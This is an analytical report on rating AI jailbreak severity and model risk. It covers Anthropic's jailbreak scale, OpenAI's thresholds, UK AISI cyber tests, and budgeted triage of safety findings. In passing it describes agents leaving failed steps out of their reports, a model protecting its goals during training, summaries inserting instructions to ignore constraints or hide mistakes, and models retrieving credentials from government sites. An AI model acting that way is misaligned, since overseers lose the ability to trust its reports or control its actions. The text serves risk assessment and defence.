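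Anthropic compares a jailbreak with the tools and information attackers already have, but this baseline depends on the attacker. A tool that costs $50,000 a year is part of a government hacking team's baseline but too expensive for most teenagers. How to choose the baseline is an open question, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI.

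The baseline can also hide a problem that developers share. Suppose three companies' models have jailbreaks that give attackers the same help, with a 50% chance of causing $20 million of harm in total. Each jailbreak adds nothing to what the other two models offer, so all three jailbreaks are rated CJS-0. A company that spent $2 million on a fix would gain nothing, because attackers would switch to another model. If all three companies fixed their models, they would spend $6 million to remove an expected loss of $10 million. A regulator able to coordinate them should therefore care about findings that each company can reasonably ignore. But coordination would fail if anyone could download a fourth model with the same ability and run it without safeguards.

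### When adding the scores is sound

Adding scores makes sense if the risk is the product of the four things the axes measure and every point multiplies the risk by the same amount. If each point tripled the risk, for example, a jailbreak with a total of 8 would be nine times as serious as one with a total of 6. A logarithmic risk matrix uses the same logic. The scale needs a special rule for zero capability gain because zero has no logarithm. Without the rule, a useless jailbreak could still get points for being public and easy to use.

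Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but the axis descriptions don't show that the steps are equal. Going from output that helps only novices to output that speeds up experts could multiply the harm many times, while going from a technique that needs several attempts to one that works first time might only double it.

The size of the steps on each axis can reverse a ranking. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. Jailbreak P is public and gives slight help with many tasks, and jailbreak Q is secret and gives expert-level help with a few.

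| | Jailbreak P | Jailbreak Q |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 |
| Breadth | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 3 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 8 |
| Relative risk if every point triples it | 1,594,323 | 6,561 |
| Relative risk if a point of capability gain multiplies it by 30 and other points double it | 122,880 | 12,960,000 |

If every point triples the risk, P is 243 times as serious as Q. With the other step sizes, Q is about 105 times as serious as P. If each point on the other axes doubles the risk, Q becomes more serious than P once each point of capability gain multiplies the risk by more than about 6.3. Experts may not be able to say whether the true multiplier is 3 or 30, but they could discuss whether it is above 6.

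Steps along a single axis may also differ in how much harm they add. Anthropic notes that when an attack has several stages, a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover all of them. If an attacker needs help with five stages, a jailbreak that covers four may be almost useless, and covering the fifth could account for nearly all the harm.

### Ties and disagreements

Two very different emergencies can share the top band, CJS-4. In June, Anthropic gave an example of the most severe class: a jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banking systems. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks is also CJS-4, even if nobody has yet used it to hurt anyone. A team with both would need to deal with the attack on the power grid first, but it could not determine that order from the band alone.

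None of the four axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak. The decision trees used for software flaws start with this question. Anthropic's June example suggests that active use would affect its response, so recording active use openly would be better than leaving it to the rater's discretion.

Raters are also likely to disagree, as CVSS users do. If one rater scores a jailbreak one point higher than another does on each of the four axes, their totals differ by four points, which is an 81-fold difference in risk if each point triples the risk. Capability gain may be especially hard to rate, because the rater must know what other AI models and security tools can do.

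Scoring each axis separately at least helps raters find the source of a disagreement. In June, the government and Anthropic could have agreed that Amazon's technique was easy to use and argued only about capability gain, which they could have tested. Anthropic could measure agreement by having its own staff, Amazon's researchers and government testers score the same 20 jailbreaks independently. If most of the differences were on one axis, a clearer definition of that axis might resolve them.

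CNAS proposes four axes. Three of them, universality, unlocks and diffusion, roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Anthropic has no separate axis for this, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task could let the model carry out most of an attack. CNAS doesn't propose adding its ratings together, which avoids the problem of unequal steps, but officials would have to judge how a universal jailbreak with minor effects compares with a narrow one with severe effects.

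### Ratings that can rise but not fall

A rater can raise the calculated band if the danger seems greater than the scores indicate, but cannot lower it. This makes it harder for a developer rating its own model to downplay an embarrassing result.

The rule also leaves overestimates in place. Suppose 90 jailbreaks deserve a high rating and 10 deserve a critical one, and the calculation rates a tenth of each group as the other. The critical band would contain 18 jailbreaks, nine of which don't belong there. Reviewers who can only raise ratings would add the missing one, bringing the total to 19. Reviewers who could also lower ratings would restore the correct 10. A fairer safeguard against self-interest would be to let an outside reviewer lower a rating if they published the reason.

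The minimum presumably applies only to the assessment that produced it. If it were permanent, a jailbreak could never be rated lower after other tools caught up, and the moving baseline would have little effect.

One of Anthropic's three example reasons for raising a rating is that an output is dangerous in itself, such as one that reveals a hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software. The rater can then raise the rating even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. This is sensible, although fixing the software may be more urgent than fixing the model.

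Another reason is that the jailbreak and other open findings are much worse together than separately. CVSS base scores and ordinary risk matrices don't account for this, and the five invented findings avoid the problem only because they are independent. Suppose one jailbreak helps with the first half of an attack and another with the second half. Each is harmless alone, but together they have a 10% chance of causing $20 million of harm, an expected loss of $2 million. If fixing the first costs $1.5 million and fixing the second costs $300,000, the developer should fix only the second, because fixing either one removes all the harm. Raising both ratings would correctly draw attention to the pair but could lead the developer to pay for an unnecessary fix.

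The third reason is that no fix will be available soon. This can raise a jailbreak's rating while weakening the case for acting on it. Suppose nobody can build the $2 million safeguard for finding A, and the only alternative is to withdraw the affected feature, which would cost $15 million. The action threshold rises from 10% to 15 / 20, or 75%. The likelihood is still 50%, so the developer should now leave the feature running, even though the jailbreak would get a higher rating. Developers should report the lack of a fix separately from the jailbreak's severity.

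### From a rating to a response

A CJS rating is not enough to decide what to do, because none of its axes measures the cost of a fix, how well it would work, or how many legitimate users it would block. The harm to legitimate users was substantial in June. Suspending Fable 5 took it away from defenders as well as attackers, and the new classifier made ordinary programming harder for some users. An open letter quoted in *Feds freaked over Fable 5* argued that taking the best tools from defenders without good reason was itself dangerous.

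Anthropic plans to use the scale to calibrate its response to new jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. This is a good rule for emergencies, when estimating the work a fix requires could take longer than putting a temporary one in place. It is less suitable for a medium-rated jailbreak, where the decision should depend on whether the fix is a one-line filter or a month of retraining.

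CNAS also recommends stronger responses as severity increases. Its options include patching the jailbreak, checking users' identities and cutting off public access, and it says the government can help protect the systems that attackers are likely to target. Since different parties would carry out these responses, a developer could make a CJS rating more useful by listing the available responses with it, along with who would carry out each one and what it would cost. The company with the $15 million withdrawal and the company with the $2 million safeguard would then have the same severity rating but different recommendations.

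The rating also does not require the developer to act. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories dispute the severity of reports and set their own timetables for fixes.

### An industry scale

The idea later moved beyond Anthropic and its partners. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November 2026 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope, and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

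A shared scale would help a government that receives reports about several companies' models in the same week. It would also give developers a reason to agree on a baseline. At present, one company could compare a jailbreak with public security tools and another with the best rival model, so their ratings would not be comparable. But a shared scale could also spread a faulty method across the industry. If the scores are added, the industry would need evidence that the steps are comparable, such as experts' estimates of how much each step multiplies the harm.

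Ownership is another concern. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and would prefer an organisation such as OWASP or the Cloud Security Alliance to run it. Moving the scale from one developer to the Forum only partly answers this, because the Forum's members are developers too. They also have a direct interest in the ratings, since a high rating for a jailbreak could cast doubt on the safeguards in a member's safety framework. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published such a framework and treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk in it.

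Resilient Cyber fears that each laboratory and regulator will adopt its own scale, leaving security teams to translate between them. As a compromise, developers could help write a common scale, and an independent body could rate the disputed cases.

### Flaws in AI agents

The CJS scale covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it can rate just one of the five invented findings. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), now at version 0.8, has a much wider scope. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, AIVSS also covers data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and misaligned agents. It focuses first on OWASP's list of core security risks for agents. It produces a numerical score from factors that include how easily someone could exploit a flaw. OWASP has also added a link to SSVC, the decision-tree method from software security.

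Where an agent is deployed can matter more than the flaw itself. Resilient Cyber contrasts a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot with the same jailbreak of an agent that can change a company's live systems. Suppose the jailbreak could cause $100,000 of harm through the chatbot and $20 million through the agent, and that limiting either system's permissions would cost $500,000. The agent's action threshold is 2.5%, meaning the limits are worth their cost if the probability of harm is higher than that. For the chatbot, they aren't worth it even if the harm is certain. The model's developer usually can't make this calculation because it doesn't know what access each customer has given the model. Resilient Cyber expects that most customers won't adjust the ratings for their own systems either, as happened with CVSS.

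Questions borrowed from software security also fit some agent failures poorly. Finding D, in which an agent leaves failed steps out of its reports, involves no attacker. A rater asked how difficult the attack is could choose the easiest answer, because the failure happens without any effort, or the hardest, because nobody can trigger it on purpose. If the only impact is high damage to the integrity of the company's records, the CVSS 3.1 formula gives a score of 7.5 (high) with the easiest answers to all four attack questions and 3.8 (low) with the hardest. An agent scale would be better if it asked how often the failure occurs in ordinary work and whether anyone would notice.

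Any score built from such answers is still ordinal unless each step stands for a known ratio. Adding a decision tree is therefore promising because it avoids arithmetic on the answers.

The tree would need to include partial remedies. Suppose the $8 million safeguard against D is retraining, which has an expected gain of $1 million. Suppose also that a program to compare the agent's reports with its activity logs costs $1 million and prevents 80% of the harm. The program's threshold is 1 / (0.8 × 30), or about 4.2%, well below the 30% likelihood, and its expected gain is $6.2 million. A developer whose tree included only retraining and doing nothing would choose retraining and miss most of that gain.

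## Rating the risks of a whole model

A jailbreak rating covers one flaw, but developers also rate whole models before deciding whether to keep training them, use them internally or release them. Individual findings then become evidence for or against the model's rating. Some schemes use capability thresholds, some use tiers of risk, and others score particular hazards. A good scheme would rank risks correctly without hiding large differences between them, lead to a definite action, and make clear what evidence would change the rating.

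### Thresholds tied to safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model is High if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological weapon using laboratory equipment without human help. OpenAI must put strong safeguards on a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, the company promised to halt development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

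Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds for biology. CB-1 covers models that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers models that can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect models approaching one.

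OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels. When OpenAI dropped the lower two, it said that the remaining thresholds "map to specific operational commitments." Crossing either one now requires an action, whereas a higher CVSS score does not. But the lower levels had given outsiders a rough idea of how quickly models were approaching the dangerous ones.

Thresholds can still put risks in the wrong order. OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, meaning death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A 0.1% chance of a $300 billion disaster is within its scope and has an expected loss of $300 million. A 50% chance of a $10 billion disaster is outside it, although the expected loss is $5 billion. OpenAI has other measures against smaller harms, but this framework includes no way to compare those harms with severe ones.

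OpenAI also sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that evaluators can measure the relevant capability. Some other risks become research categories. Finding E, the sign that the model protects its goals during training, would probably belong to the category for models that undermine their safeguards. OpenAI requires a response to such a finding only if the model is High or Critical in one of the three main areas. The argument for the model's safeguards must then remain sound despite the finding. The same sign could therefore decide whether a strong model is released but have no bearing on the release of a weak one. This is reasonable, since a model with few dangerous abilities can do less damage if it resists control.

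OpenAI rates a model's biological risk by comparing the help it gives with the tools available in 2021. Its ratings therefore don't fall when rival models catch up, whereas ratings on Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale can. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the frameworks of 12 companies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across the industry.

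### Tiers and acceptable risk in the EU

A provider can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarizes the framework it uses. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would cover the $10 billion disaster.

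OpenAI uses three tiers of capability for each of three risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of human control. The top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. After assigning a tier, OpenAI considers the scale and probability of the harm that remains with safeguards in place, allows a safety margin, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards.

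A model's rating should account for the risk that remains after safeguards, because a more capable model can be safer in use. Suppose a Tier 3 model would have an expected loss of $400 million without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of the harm, leaving $20 million. A Tier 2 model would have an expected loss of only $60 million without safeguards, but its safeguards prevent half of the harm, leaving $30 million. A developer that ranked the models by tier would work on the Tier 3 model first, even though the Tier 2 model has the higher remaining expected loss.

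OpenAI also records why it considers a risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate those reasons. Knowing these conditions would be more useful to an evaluator than knowing the tier, because the evaluator could test for them directly.

But the summary gives no probability of harm at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Other companies' frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks below 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two managers could agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and still disagree about whether that is acceptable.

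### Hazard scores and risk bands

Another design scores each hazard separately. Raters judge its likelihood, severity and observability, then multiply the ratings to get a score from 1 to 64. Observability has the same role as detection in the risk priority number that car makers abandoned. Suppose each rating runs from 1 to 4, with these invented bands:

| Rating | Likelihood | Harm ($ million) | Chance that nobody notices in time |
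|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below 10 | Below 10% |
| 2 | 1–10% | 10–100 | 10–40% |
| 3 | 10–40% | 100–1,000 | 40–70% |
| 4 | Above 40% | Above 1,000 | Above 70% |

An agent that corrupts customer records has a 50% chance of causing $20 million of harm if nobody intervenes, and a 25% chance that nobody notices in time. It scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16, and its expected loss is 0.5 × $20 million × 0.25 = $2.5 million. A model that could help criminals attack a payment network has a 5% chance of causing $5 billion of harm if nobody intervenes, and the same 25% chance that nobody notices in time. It also scores 16 (2 × 4 × 2), but its expected loss is 0.05 × $5 billion × 0.25 = $62.5 million, 25 times as large.

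A small change can reverse the order. If monitoring of the agent got worse and the chance of missing the problem rose to 45%, the problem's score would rise to 24. It would then rank above the payment hazard, although its expected loss would be only $4.5 million.

The 64 possible combinations of ratings produce only 16 different scores, and nine of the combinations score 12. A developer could attach a required response to each range of scores, but nobody could tell from a score of 16 which rating to check. For the payment hazard, the likelihood would be a good rating to check first. If it were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected loss would fall to a tenth, but the score would only halve.

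*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more careful method, adapted from the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace how a feature of an AI system could lead to harm in society. They estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card. Tenfold bands avoid the worst reversals but leave many ties, as in a logarithmic risk matrix. The recorded assumptions help assessors see what would change an estimate. For example, if a low rating depends on attackers being unable to buy some piece of equipment, assessors have reason to revise it when they learn of a cheap supplier.

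Rating a whole model requires combining its hazards, because comparing models only by their worst hazard can rank them incorrectly. Suppose one model has a single hazard with an expected loss of $50 million, and another has 20 independent hazards with expected losses of $4 million each. The second model is worse, with a total expected loss of $80 million, but comparing only the worst hazards would rate the first as worse. Adding the losses solves this only if the estimates are precise enough. If the assessors know only that each of the 20 hazards has an expected loss between $1 million and $10 million, the total could be anywhere from $20 million to $200 million.

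Wisakanto and colleagues want decision makers to use the report card alongside other evidence and criteria for acceptable risk. It does not prescribe an action. Its main advantage over thresholds is that assessors may find hazards that no threshold covers, because they search systematically, starting from the system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act. Most of the companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

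### What happens at the line

A threshold score connects a finding to a decision, but the finding's relevance changes abruptly at that score. The safeguard against finding B, the ambiguous biology result, costs $25 million and prevents $800 million of harm. Suppose the developer gives every new model a biology test, and the likelihood of harm rises steadily with the score. The developer's policy requires the safeguard for any model that scores above a fixed threshold. The last two columns show the expected cost of following the policy, including the cost of any safeguard, with the threshold at 60 or 80.

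| Test score | Likelihood of harm | Expected loss without safeguard ($ million) | Cost with line at 60 ($ million) | Cost with line at 80 ($ million) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 45 | 1% | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 59 | 3% | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 61 | 3.25% | 26 | 25 | 26 |
| 79 | 10% | 80 | 25 | 80 |
| 81 | 11% | 88 | 25 | 25 |

With the line at 60, the developer does nothing about a model that scores 59 but spends $25 million on one that scores 61, although the expected loss rises only from $24 million to $26 million. This looks arbitrary but does little damage, because the line is close to the action threshold of 3.1%. If a noisy test gave the 61-point model a score of 59, the mistake would cost only $1 million. With the line at 80, the developer loses $55 million on a model that scores 79, so putting the line in the right place matters far more than measuring scores to within a point or two.

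The line also determines which studies are worth running. A second test could be valuable for a model that scores 59 but worthless for one that scores 45, if no plausible result would raise the lower score above 60. Moving a model from 61 to 59 saves its developer $25 million at once, so the developer has a strong motive to dispute a close result, particularly if other people would bear most of the harm. Intermediate steps, such as tighter access controls starting at 50 points, would make each dispute less important.

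Developers also need a rule for doubtful cases. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. "Cannot rule out" is vague, but an action threshold could make it exact. For the biology safeguard, the phrase would mean that the likelihood of harm might be above 3.1%. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give that possibility.

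### The "Critical" cyber rating

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

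Most of the evidence OpenAI described concerned unknown flaws. Astra found some in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a web page. It also found a way for an ordinary user of a hardened operating system to gain full control.

UK AISI tested whether AI models could carry out complete attacks on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). UK AISI said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

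All 12 runs succeeded, so if the runs were independent, the true success rate on this network is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. It is less certain how well the network represents the targets in OpenAI's threshold, because it had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. UK AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the success rate does not apply to the released models.

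Irregular, another outside evaluator, reports a less clear-cut result in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets." Irregular, UK AISI and OpenAI could all be right, because the threshold does not specify which defences make a target hardened. A published list of defences would help outsiders apply the same standard.

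The December result probably had little effect on OpenAI's safeguards, because the company had already rated both models Critical. A failure on Zero Energy would not necessarily have reversed that rating, since the ability to exploit unknown flaws is enough to earn it. Others had more reason to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had reviewed the network's design, told organisations to reassess their resilience. Successful runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168, so a company that relied on a well-protected network being expensive to hack would need to reconsider how long that protection would last. UK AISI had spent five months building the network and now needed a harder test.

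The Critical rating also does not show the large difference between the two models. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no level above Critical to separate them.

### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Showing that a model is below a threshold is harder. Anthropic judged in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, after its exercise with expert teams had shown large time savings but low feasibility scores. Mowshowitz quotes other mixed results. Thirteen of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in a scenario about rare earths. But the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and cited research only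 superficially connected to the problem.

CB-2 concerns replacing rare experts, whose value lies partly in knowing which ideas are new and likely to succeed. The low feasibility scores and the poor judgement therefore seem more relevant than the time saved, which shows how much faster experts can work, and Anthropic's decision was reasonable on this evidence. Even so, Mowshowitz describes such assessments as ultimately based on "vibes", because Anthropic collects many results and then makes an overall judgement.

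Gekker and colleagues advise agreeing on thresholds in advance. If Anthropic did this, it might decide that two plans with a feasibility score of 6 would lead to a larger study, and four such plans to stronger safeguards.

Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in danger before it happened. Each model does a little better than the last, until someone finds a way to overcome the weaknesses that have kept the models below the line. This might not require a new model. Teams in the exercise had significant problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily due to the model's abilities, so better software might raise the scores after Anthropic had made its decision.

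Small chances of error also accumulate. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that this improvement pushed the model past the threshold. But if each of ten releases had an independent 3% chance of crossing it unnoticed, there would be a 26% chance that at least one had done so. Retesting released models with better tools would reduce this risk, and so would comparing each model with a fixed standard instead of its predecessor.

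### Committing before the results arrive

A major argument for thresholds is that developers can publish them before they have results to defend. OpenAI published its conditions for Critical in April 2025, more than a year before it gave Astra that rating, so outsiders could compare their own tests with them. A manager under pressure to release a model would find it hard to argue that the abilities listed in those conditions had become harmless. Severity scores leave more room for bargaining. The CVSS raters, for example, chose answers to reach a score they already had in mind.

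OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. But a two-week pause in some training followed the break-in at Hugging Face, so the threshold was not the only reason for caution.

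OpenAI then judged for itself that the safeguards were good enough. Its 2025 framework had defined Critical abilities but had not yet specified the safeguards for them, so outsiders could check the rating against an earlier standard more easily than they could check the safeguards. The company's leaders can also reject recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

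Other developers keep similar discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pauses in development. On 65 weighted criteria, the frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers scored written commitments, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score.

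Companies can also change their thresholds. The contents of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report list updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. Such changes may correct mistakes, and publishing them lets outsiders object. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. If complying meant a delay that cost $25 million, a single $1 million fine would do little to deter a violation.

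A numerical threshold is harder to reinterpret. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is whether AI lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, and cites METR's estimate that AI speeds up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Even the higher figure would be below OpenAI's fivefold threshold if the two measures were comparable. Mowshowitz and Anthropic could then argue about whether the measurement was right and whether five was too high.

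## Working through a whole queue of findings

After rating a model as a whole, a developer still has to deal with the individual findings, often within days. A safety team of three might have 40 findings about one model and two weeks until a release meeting. The team can't calculate the value of further study for every finding, but it can settle most of them with much less work.

### Shortening the queue

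The team should begin by merging duplicates and grouping findings that share a cause, because one fix may deal with a whole group. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) describes a review in which OpenAI found that its models had affected four Australian government websites during training and evaluation. In each case the models were looking for statistics, so tighter limits on their internet access would address all four. But the four agencies needed different information. A model ran commands and retrieved credentials at the Medicare statistics service, whereas the material agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public. A group therefore needs one entry for the repair and a separate entry for each organisation that has to be told.

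Findings that look alike may have different causes. *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (Gibson, 2026) lists two cases involving the summaries that models write to continue a long task. An unreleased model inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints, while many instances of GPT-5.6 Sol added instructions to conceal mistakes from the user. A team that filed both under "bad summaries" might fix only one. Retesting every case in the group after the fix would reveal the error. If the team instead treated findings with the same cause as separate, engineers would do the same repair twice.

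If merging leaves 28 findings, the team should pick out the urgent ones and act on them immediately, before ranking the rest. A finding is urgent if harm is already happening, or if someone could prevent harm today using what the team already knows. A security flaw in another organisation's website qualifies, because only the owner can fix it. If the team labels too many findings urgent, most of them will turn out to have needed no action that week. If it overlooks an urgent finding, its records will later show a long gap between discovery and the first action.

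The team fast-tracks two findings. For each of the other 26, it writes down whose decision the finding could change, and how. Nobody can name a decision for eight of these, so the team records them and sets them aside. The most common mistake at this step is to consider only the developer's decision about its own release. The team discovers this mistake when a customer or government agency hears about a finding that was set aside as irrelevant and immediately changes its plans.

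The remaining 18 findings need rough estimates of the likelihood, the harm and the cost of a response, which takes four and a half hours at 15 minutes each. A range is enough for the likelihood if it lies entirely on one side of the action threshold. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends a similar combination of simple quantitative models and managers' judgement instead of qualitative rankings.

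Suppose a queue holds 18 findings. For nine of them the whole range lies above the threshold, and for five it lies below. Only the other four, whose ranges cross their thresholds, need a calculation of EVPI, the most any study could be worth. If a finding's EVPI exceeds the price of a study, the team calculates EVSI, the value of the particular study it has in mind. At half a day each, the four findings take two days.

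Ranges that are too narrow make findings look settled when they are not. If the team intends its ranges to contain the truth 80% of the time, later evidence should put about one value in five outside them. If half fall outside, the team is overconfident. The team can also easily overestimate how accurate a study will be when it does the study calculations. A run of inconclusive studies is a sign of this.

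### Choosing a set under a budget

The team now has nine findings worth fixing and may not have enough money to fix them all. If it ranks them by loss avoided per dollar and buys safeguards from the top of the list until the money runs out, it may miss the set of safeguards with the greatest total benefit. According to *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009), this generally happens when safeguards reduce risk by uncertain but correlated amounts. Cox finds this fault in systems for rating software vulnerabilities and in business risk matrices, among others.

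In the example of the five invented findings, overlap causes the problem even without uncertainty about the safeguards. The ranking by loss avoided per dollar is A, C, D, B, E. A developer with $10 million would buy the safeguards against the cyber jailbreak (A) and the small factual errors (C) for a total of $2.5 million. The remaining $7.5 million would not cover the $8 million safeguard against omitted failed steps (D).

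| Safeguards bought | Cost ($ million) | Loss avoided if the findings are independent ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) | Loss avoided if the fix for D also removes C ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A and C | 2.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| A and D | 10 | 19 | 9 | 20.9 | 10.9 |

If the findings are independent, fixing A and D avoids more loss than fixing A and C, but A and C are still the better purchase as long as the developer can use the unspent money elsewhere. But C and D might have the same cause, such as a failure to check work before reporting it, so that retraining the model to fix D also removes C. Fixing A and D would then avoid $20.9 million of losses for the full $10 million, and would be the better purchase even after subtracting costs. The list doesn't reflect this because it values each safeguard separately.

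With this overlap, the best set for a budget of $2.5 million is A and C, but for $10 million it is A and D. No fixed priority list can produce that result, because with a list, a larger budget would only add safeguards, not remove the one against C.

Safeguards can also fail together. For example, a team might have the budget for two of three equally expensive defences against A, which has an expected loss of $10 million. One filter stops the attack 60% of the time. A second filter stops it 55% of the time but misses everything the first one misses. Account monitoring stops it 50% of the time, and its failures are independent of the filters'. Ranking the defences by how often each stops the attack would put the two filters first, and together they would avoid $6 million of the expected loss. The better filter and the monitoring would stop the attack 80% of the time and avoid $8 million.

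Even when the expected savings can be added together, correlation between failures matters if the decision maker especially fears large losses. Suppose two safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, and each failure costs $100 million. The expected loss is $100 million whether or not the failures are correlated. But the chance of losing $200 million is 50% if the safeguards always fail together, compared with 25% if they fail independently.

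*A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025) defines the goal as minimising the total risk score of a system's components within limits on resources and operations. This is a better goal than producing a correctly ordered list, but adding up separately calculated scores can count the same harm twice. *Plan Interdiction Games* (2018) describes a practical way to account for this overlap, in which the defender picks the vulnerability whose repair would most reduce the remaining risk, recalculates, and repeats until the risk falls below a target. In that paper's model of attackers' plans, patching fewer than ten vulnerabilities reduced the risk dramatically.

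With this method, the team would choose the better of the two filters and then the monitoring, because the other filter would add nothing. The method can fail when either of two jailbreaks is enough for the same attack. Fixing only one achieves nothing, so the team might select neither. A computer can avoid this by checking every possible set of findings, since even 15 findings have only 32,768 sets. Estimating the overlaps is harder, because 15 findings form 105 pairs. The team could limit the work to pairs that share a cause, a target or a safeguard. If it misses an important overlap, it may later work on a problem that an earlier fix has already removed.

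### Which study to run first

Studies need the same treatment, because the answer to one can change the value of another. For finding B, the ambiguous biology result, there is a 10% chance that the model gives real uplift and a 20% chance that someone would misuse it. Learning whether the first is true is worth $13.5 million on its own, and learning whether the second is true is worth $11 million.

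Suppose the developer settles the misuse question first. If nobody would misuse the model, the uplift study becomes worthless. If someone would, the likelihood of harm rises to 10% and the developer would buy the $25 million safeguard. An uplift study would have a 90% chance of showing that purchase to be unnecessary, so it would be worth $22.5 million. Averaged over both possible results of the misuse study, the uplift study is worth 0.2 × $22.5 million = $4.5 million, a third of its value alone.

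The order of the studies also affects the cost, because the developer can stop as soon as either answer is no. If the uplift study costs $2 million and the misuse study costs $1 million, stopping after the first study costs $2 million or $1 million, depending on which one the developer runs first.

| Plan | Expected cost of studies ($ million) | Expected cost of studies and safeguard ($ million) |
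|---|---:|---:|
| Both at once | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3.5 |
| Uplift first | 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Misuse first | 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4 | 1.9 |

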